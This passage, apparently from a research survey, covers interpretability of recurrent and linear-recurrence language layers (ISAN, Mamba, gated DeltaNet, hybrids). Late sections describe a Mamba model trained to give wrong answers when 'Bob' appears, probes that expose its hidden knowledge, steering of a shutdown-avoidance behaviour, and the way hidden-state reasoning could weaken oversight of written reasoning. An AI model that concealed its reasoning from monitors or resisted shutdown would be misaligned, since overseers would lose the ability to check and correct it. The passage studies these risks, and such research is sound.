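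The networks in the 2019 study may therefore share fixed points partly because gradient descent finds those solutions first. This similarity would still help analysts study normally trained networks. It would help less with a network trained under unusual pressures, because a search for fixed points could miss its memory altogether.

The same variety appears in networks whose units can learn how quickly to respond. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that such networks learned several internal structures for the same task and training objective, although the group of units behind the slowest rhythm largely kept its relative independence across runs. The paper recommends checking a mechanism in several independently trained networks before ruling out that it is specific to one run.

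### Does equal capacity leave the choice free?

If every architecture performed equally well, a designer could pick the easiest one to interpret. The best evidence for equal performance comes from Collins and colleagues, who compared six carefully tuned architectures at several sizes and depths.

They measured how much a network can learn by having it memorise random yes-or-no labels for random inputs. There is no pattern to discover, so the network has to store every label in its weights. If it recalls a fraction p of b labels correctly, it has stored

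$$b\,\bigl(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr)$$

bits. For 1,000 labels, perfect recall means 1,000 bits, and 90 per cent recall means about 531. The architectures all stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5 for the larger networks. Gates lowered the figure slightly. The networks could also remember about one number from their input for each hidden unit, whatever the architecture.

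On tasks that are easy to train, researchers can choose largely freely among architectures, and the ISAN's tie with the LSTM on Text8 fits this pattern. The choice is more constrained on harder tasks. Collins and colleagues found that one-layer plain RNNs could learn to count several kinds of bracket and to add numbers written as text, but only after far more tuning than gated networks needed. On the addition task, the best plain RNN was still improving after more than 2,400 training runs. In deep networks, only the gated designs could solve these tasks.

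Collins and colleagues also tried 1,000 random choices of training settings on the bracket task. With one layer, training broke down in 12.0 per cent of trials for the LSTM, 21.5 per cent for the plain RNN and 56.7 per cent for a ReLU network initialised to copy its state unchanged. Someone who can't do much tuning would therefore get more failed runs or worse performance from a simpler architecture. They recommend gated networks for any task that is even moderately hard to learn.

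Storing random labels is also a poor test of what a network can compute. The LSTM and GRU had nearly equal storage capacity, but when Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained both to count letters, the LSTM generalised far beyond its training range, while the GRU failed even within that range. Collins and colleagues found no sign that networks were limited by the kind of arithmetic they could do, but their tasks didn't require unlimited counting.

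Simpler architectures can also mean larger networks. An LSTM with N units has about 4N² recurrent weights, while a plain RNN has N², so a plain RNN with as many parameters as a 100-unit LSTM has about 200 units to explain. ReLU networks, which are convenient because they are piecewise linear, stored only about 3.5 bits per parameter, so they would need about 40 per cent more parameters to match a network that stores 5.

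So equal capacity supports choosing an architecture for its interpretability when the task is easy to learn and either network can compute the answer. The argument also assumes that the simpler network is easier to explain once both have learned the task, which Collins and colleagues didn't test.

### Similarity is not ease of explanation

None of these comparisons tests that premise. They measure how similar the networks are, but even very different networks can be equally easy or hard to understand. None of the studies compared how long it took to explain a GRU and a plain RNN, or how well the explanations predicted each network's errors.

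The circuits that Tolmachev and Engel fitted accounted for 89 to 92 per cent of the variance in the tanh networks' activity, but only 71 to 81 per cent in the ReLU and sigmoid networks. If piecewise linearity were the main thing that made a network easy to summarise, we would expect the circuits to fit the ReLU networks best. However, the circuits accounted for 95 to 97 per cent of the variance in the outputs of all three kinds of network, and the activity they missed may not matter for the task.

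A reliable test for shared algorithms could save work, because an analyst could explain only the easiest of several equivalent networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to state the algorithm. They make altered copies of network A by changing only parts that don't affect how it does the task. Then they check whether each copy's activity is closer to A's or to network B's. If A and B use the same algorithm, the copies should be closer to each network about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the copies are always closer to A, the score is 0.

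They checked this on transformers they had written by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four versions sorted the list and two counted its entries, and the researchers generated 100 variants of each. Variants of the same version scored high when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting versions and only 0.01 between sorting and counting versions.

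Sun and Toneva did not test recurrent networks. Their score also depends on how well a linear map can turn one network's activity into another's. SVCCA, which also relies on linear maps, sometimes grouped RNNs by activation function instead of by whether they could do the task. Their method would need a similar check on hand-written RNNs before anyone used it to transfer an explanation from a plain RNN to an LSTM.

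### An experiment that would measure it

To find out whether architecture affects how hard a network is to explain, researchers would have to measure that difficulty directly. They could train ISANs, almost-linear RNNs, plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs on the same tasks, using symbols as inputs because an ISAN needs them. Suitable tasks would range from bracket counting and random finite-state machines to longer sums in modular arithmetic and a small amount of text. Researchers would need to train several networks of each architecture from different random starts, since a single network might learn an unusually clear or obscure solution.

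The networks should have similar accuracy, because a more accurate network might be easier to analyse simply because it has fewer errors to explain. The researchers would also have to make the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of parameters and once with equal numbers of units, because the two conditions favour different architectures.

Analysts would then receive networks in random order and have a fixed number of hours to study each one, using any method. They should not know the exact rule behind the training data, because otherwise they could write down the intended algorithm and attribute it to the network. Giles and colleagues took a similar precaution in 1991 when they extracted an automaton for a grammar they hadn't looked at.

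Before seeing any test results, the analysts would commit to predictions of the network's accuracy, the inputs on which it fails, and the effect of altering particular units or weights. The score should depend mostly on how well they predict failures, because anyone who assumes that a 95 per cent accurate network is always right will match 95 per cent of its outputs but none of its errors. Comparing the analysts' predictions with those of an automaton or program fitted only to the network's outputs would show how much they had gained by studying the weights.

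To separate the effects of gates from those of squashing functions, researchers could also train gated and ungated networks, each with and without a nonlinearity on the hidden state, and compare the scores after equal effort. If the LSTMs did worse than ISANs that had learned the same rule equally well, that would directly support the contrast Foerster and colleagues drew in 2017. If the scores were similar, the contrast would be due more to the methods available then than to the architectures.

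Training five networks for each combination of five architectures and four tasks would produce 100 networks. Analysing them by hand, at 40 hours each, would take one person 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Automatic methods would be faster and more consistent, but they can favour one architecture. MIPS, for example, works best when the state update is affine, so a comparison that used it alone would partly measure how well MIPS suits each network.

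## Language models with linear recurrences

Since 2023, recurrence has returned to large language models in layers that resemble the ISAN more than the LSTM. These layers use linear recurrences, in which each state is an affine function of the previous one, with coefficients that depend on the input. If affine updates are what makes a recurrent network tractable, these layers should be easier to analyse than an LSTM's.

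Foerster and colleagues wanted affine updates for analysis, but the designers of newer models wanted them for speed. Affine steps can be combined in any grouping, so a processor can combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4. An LSTM has to finish each step before it can start the next. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) explain in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that grouping affine steps lets Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs from 2023, process a whole training text in parallel.

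### Which models use them

A transformer's attention layers compare each new token with every earlier one. To do so, they store two vectors, a key and a value, for every token read so far, so their memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory for one standard attention layer at 512 mebibytes and for one of its recurrent layers at about 1 mebibyte.

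Most recent models with recurrent layers are hybrids that keep some attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mainly from Mamba-2 and feed-forward layers, with a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents two newer hybrids with 120 billion and 30 billion parameters. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi brand, built its largest model on Kimi Delta Attention, which is a linear recurrence despite its name (Kimi, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the same layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses the closely related gated DeltaNet, according to the model card that SemiAnalysis cites.

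In the largest of these models, each token passes through only part of the network, so the table gives two sizes.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Recurrent layer | Where attention remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Kimi Delta Attention | Every fourth layer, and layer 93 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | Mamba-2 | A few layers |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion (17 billion) | Gated DeltaNet | Every fourth layer |
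| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion (3 billion) | Kimi Delta Attention | One layer in four |
| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion (all) | Gated DeltaNet | Every fourth layer |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 3 billion (all) | Mamba | Beside the recurrence in each block |

Olmo Hybrid is the best test of how the recurrent layers affect performance, because its developers had already trained a very similar transformer, Olmo 3. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones and kept most other things the same. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. In 2017, restricting the ISAN to affine updates had made it somewhat less accurate on harder text. A hybrid with affine updates can evidently improve on a strong transformer, although its remaining attention layers contribute to that result.

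### One layer, written out

A Mamba layer runs many small recurrences side by side, one for each channel, which is one number in the vector that represents a token. For a single channel, the layer computes

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t, \qquad \bar A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's value at token t, $h_t$ is its state and $y_t$ is its output. A is a fixed diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are negative. The layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\Delta_t$ from each token's vector. It uses linear maps for $B_t$ and $C_t$. For $\Delta_t$, it uses a linear map followed by softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU that keeps $\Delta_t$ positive.

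The number $\Delta_t$ works as a gate. If it is large, the old state decays almost to nothing and the layer writes the new token strongly. If it is close to zero, the state hardly changes. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) treats $\Delta_t$ as an input gate and the decay it produces as a forget gate.

An LSTM's gates read the hidden state, but Mamba's gate reads only the current token's vector. Once an analyst knows the layer's inputs, all its coefficients are therefore fixed numbers, and the update is affine in the state. Starting from zero, it multiplies out just as the ISAN's update does:

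$$y_i = \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i^\top\,\bar A_i\,\bar A_{i-1}\cdots\bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j.$$

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, arranged these numbers in a matrix and pointed out that it resembles the one a transformer computes. In a transformer, each output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, and each weight depends on how well the earlier token's key vector matches the later token's query vector. In Mamba, $C_i$ acts as the query and $\bar B_j$ as the key. The product of decays, which has no counterpart in standard attention, makes the weight also depend on every token in between.

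For example, a channel might have a single number as its state, with A = −1, B = C = 1 and an input of 1 at each of three tokens. If the gate is 0.693 at the first token and 0.105 at the other two, the decay factors are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9.

| Output at | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.69 | | | 0.69 |
| Token 2 | 0.62 | 0.11 | | 0.73 |
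| Token 3 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

The first token still supplies most of the output two tokens later, because its gate was wide open and the next two gates were nearly closed. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, Mamba's can be negative and can have any sum.

There are also many more of these matrices than in a transformer, because each entry of each channel's state gives its own matrix, whereas a transformer computes one per attention head. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision version of Mamba, with 384 channels in a layer, to a transformer with three heads. If each channel's state had only one entry, the Mamba layer would produce about a hundred times as many matrices as the transformer layer, and the number grows in proportion to the number of entries.

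### Why the split stops at the layer

The first layer of a Mamba model comes closest to an ISAN. Its coefficients depend only on the last few tokens, which a short filter mixes together. The second layer's coefficients depend on all the text so far, because its inputs are the first layer's outputs, which carry that history.

Exact attribution fails here. Suppose a layer's input is 3, with 1 coming from the first token and 2 from the second through earlier layers. The layer writes $\Delta B x$ to its state. It computes all three factors from its input, so suppose, as a simplification, that it writes the input's square, 9. The first token alone would have caused it to write 1, and the second alone 4. The remaining 4 comes from the two together, and the equations don't assign it to either. An LSTM has the same problem because it also multiplies changing signals, but it does so in the step between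 tokens, while Mamba does so in the step between layers.

More nonlinear operations lie between the layers. Each block multiplies the recurrence's output by another gate, applies a curved function called SiLU and normalises the result. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reviews how they affect layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output's score back through the network and must keep the total the same at every layer. Mamba's input-dependent coefficients break that requirement, so the method needs special rules.

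An analyst could freeze every gate and coefficient at its value on one text. The network would then be linear, and its output for that text would split exactly into a sum of contributions, much as Golden's matrices split a transformer's output. But these contributions would leave out whatever had set the gates.

Ali and colleagues used a rougher approximation. They averaged the matrices over the channels of each layer, added an identity matrix for the connection that carries information past the layer, and multiplied the results together. They then checked whether the resulting map picked out the object that the model had recognised in an image. The map was correct for 71.0 per cent of pixels with Mamba and 66.8 per cent with a transformer. With a method that also used gradients, the transformer scored 79.3 per cent and Mamba 74.7 per cent. They point out that such scores are comparisons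 of explanation methods and don't show that one model is more explainable than another.

### Transformer tools on recurrent models

In an early study, Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI tested whether methods developed for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV models with up to seven billion parameters.

They first tried steering, which adds a vector to the network's activity to change its behaviour. To compute the vector, they took the average activity on answers with a behaviour and subtracted the average on answers without it. The behaviours included flattery, refusal and a wish to avoid being shut down. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. For several behaviours, including flattery and refusal, it had little or no effect on either model.

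A recurrent model can be steered through its state as well as its activations. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between the states that "Use French" and "Write in English" produced in RWKV, and added half of it just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. Steering the state and activations together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

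They also trained Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Then they trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a true answer above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The main probes averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 over eleven tasks, slightly better than in the transformer. On two arithmetic tasks, however, both models' probes were at chance. Mamba therefore still represents many correct answers that it was trained not to give.

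None of this establishes a mechanism, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no methods for tracing circuits, which others soon began to do. In 2024, Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau extended work on locating and editing facts from transformers to Mamba. In 2025, Aviv Bick and colleagues found that a few specialised heads carry out retrieval in both transformers and recurrent models, but that the recurrent models combine the information less sharply.

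Researchers have studied these models much less than transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes this imbalance, which exists despite dedicated software for analysing Mamba. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. As with LSTMs in 2017, any gap in understanding may exist partly because few people have studied the models.

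### Gates that respond too late

Pure Mamba models are poor at retrieving details from long texts. The usual explanation is that their fixed-size state can't hold everything. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested this with an artificial phone book. They named the person whose number they wanted before listing the entries, so the model had to remember only one ten-digit number. Mamba still did badly as the list grew.

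Their main model was a Mamba-2 network with eight billion parameters. When they flagged the right entry by putting the word "target" in front of it, the model's accuracy on long phone books more than doubled. They then ran the model on the flagged and unflagged versions of each phone book and recorded its gates at the ten digits of the number. Copying the gate values from the flagged version into the unflagged one raised accuracy almost to the flagged level, and copying them the other way lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the gates at those ten digits by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100 per cent or close to zero. The state can evidently hold the number, but the gates often don't write it strongly enough.

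To find out why, the researchers trained probes to tell from a token's vector whether it belonged to the requested entry. The probes succeeded after one or two layers with the flag, but their accuracy took nearly ten layers to level off without it. The gates took longer to reflect the same information, improving over roughly another ten layers. But correcting the gates helped most in the early and middle layers of the 56-layer network, so some of the layers that needed to store the number had already processed it by the time the gates could distinguish the right entry.

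This is a tested mechanism for one kind of failure. A second model, which has 7.3 billion parameters and was trained for programming, showed similar trends. The explanation doesn't predict which phone books the model will get wrong, and it comes from an artificial task. It also shows how an attribution with frozen gates could mislead, since it would attribute the answer to the digits and none of it to the earlier request, which opened the gates.

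An LSTM's gate could respond to the request directly, because it reads the hidden state where the network stores the request. Mamba's gate can respond only after earlier layers have added the information to the token's own vector. Yarden and colleagues suggest that this design may be a fundamental bottleneck, though training that favours nearby context could also be responsible. They mention giving the gate other inputs as a possible remedy, but if the layer's own state were one of them, the update would no longer be affine in the state. The affine update that makes one layer easy to split may therefore also make the model worse at retrieval.

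### What the recurrent state does in a hybrid

In a hybrid model, attention can handle retrieval in place of the recurrence. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of memory separately in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let each model read a context, kept either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state, reset the other, and then asked a question.

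With only the keys and values, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at looking up an item in a small dictionary or list. With only the recurrent state, they scored zero, even on very short lists. But when the context contained an instruction to answer in a particular language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70 to 80 per cent of the models' accuracy at following it, while the keys and values alone preserved about 1 per cent. After "Answer only in French", a model with only the keys and values could name French as the requested language but kept answering in English.

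Resetting half of a model's memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, so some of these failures could be side effects of the reset. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also ran a test that left neither memory empty. They combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another, and each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language of the second. This supports the view that the keys and values hold the dictionary entries while the recurrent state holds the language instruction. It also agrees with the work of Paulo and colleagues, who made RWKV write in French by changing its state.

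The recurrent state also retained some information about the context's content. After reading a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often misidentified "sleep" as one of the listed words. They made similar mistakes with "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely when the list contained only one half of the compound. The state seems to keep meanings and parts of words without recording which parts belonged together.

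These experiments show what each memory contributes, but not how the weights produce the effect. Recurrent models without attention can do some exact retrieval, but the recurrent part of these hybrids did none, so an explanation of retrieval in pure Mamba may not apply to the Mamba layers in a hybrid such as Nemotron.

### The price of a simple recurrence

Mamba's diagonal matrices make each entry of the state easy to follow, but they also limit what a layer can compute. For example, a layer might have to track whether the number of b's in a text so far is even or odd. If the text contains only b's, the layer's coefficients are the same at every step. An entry that is halved and then increased by 1 at each step goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 as it approaches 2. The 21st b changes it by only about a millionth, so rounding soon makes odd and even indistinguishable.

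Every entry of Mamba's state behaves in this way, because its decay factor lies between 0 and 1. Adding layers doesn't help, because once the first layer's output stops changing, the second layer receives the same input at every step and settles too. A factor of −1 would solve the problem, as it did for the one-value network whose value changed sign at each "b". William Merrill, who also led the work on Olmo Hybrid, described limits of this kind with other colleagues in 2024.

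Gated DeltaNet has a richer update. Its state is a matrix S that stores values under keys, and in the version that Olmo Hybrid uses, it changes by the rule

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top.$$

Here $k_t$ is a unit-length key vector, $v_t$ is the new value, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1. The layer computes all four from its input, so the update is still affine in the state. The original version has β in place of 2β, so it subtracts a fraction β of the value stored under the key. It can erase that value but not reverse its sign. With 2β, the layer can subtract up to twice the stored value. If α and β are both nearly 1, a stored 5 becomes almost −5, so the layer can track whether a count is odd or even.

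The same rule can also exchange two entries. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ and both α and β at 1,

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the swap that the small ISAN performed when it read a "b". A single step can't move three entries round in a circle, because that takes two swaps. An ISAN can do it in one step, since each symbol has a full matrix of its own. Gated DeltaNet therefore recovers only part of the ISAN's power, but it needs far fewer parameters. Because α and β stay below 1, its memory also fades.

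Many of the large models don't use the stronger version. Merrill and colleagues report that Qwen3.5 and two earlier hybrids, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, lack the doubled β. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate decay for each row of its state, whereas gated DeltaNet has one per head. The makers of AliceAI-Foundation switched to Kimi Delta Attention after it improved their test models' mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 points. But finer control over forgetting doesn't help a model tell odd from even. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) proves that the eigenvalues of Kimi Delta Attention's transition matrix are all real and between 0 and 1, so its state also settles when the same token repeats.

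Merrill and colleagues prove that their hybrid, which adds attention to the stronger recurrence, can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that part of this argument relies on an unproven conjecture from complexity theory.

The richer recurrence is harder to interpret. In Mamba, an old token's weight is a sum of separate terms, one for each entry of the state, and each term contains an ordinary product of decay factors. In gated DeltaNet, the weight contains a product of matrices that mix the entries, and the order of the matrices matters. The split within a layer is still exact but, like the ISAN's split on text, it gives less insight into what the layer is doing.

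### Reasoning in hidden states

Recurrent layers could also make models harder to supervise. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued that models which reasoned in hidden states instead of text would be harder to monitor. A hybrid can still write its steps down, but it may need to write fewer of them. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads* proves that a hybrid can solve certain problems with less written working than a transformer needs, because the recurrent state keeps track of intermediate results. Researchers can also inspect hidden states, and probes have recovered correct answers from a Mamba model trained to give wrong ones. But those probes made many mistakes, and the researchers knew which question to train them on. Even a partial record in plain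 language is easier to check than a matrix of numbers. Still, transformers also compute a great deal that they don't write down, which is a reason to develop better ways of reading hidden states.
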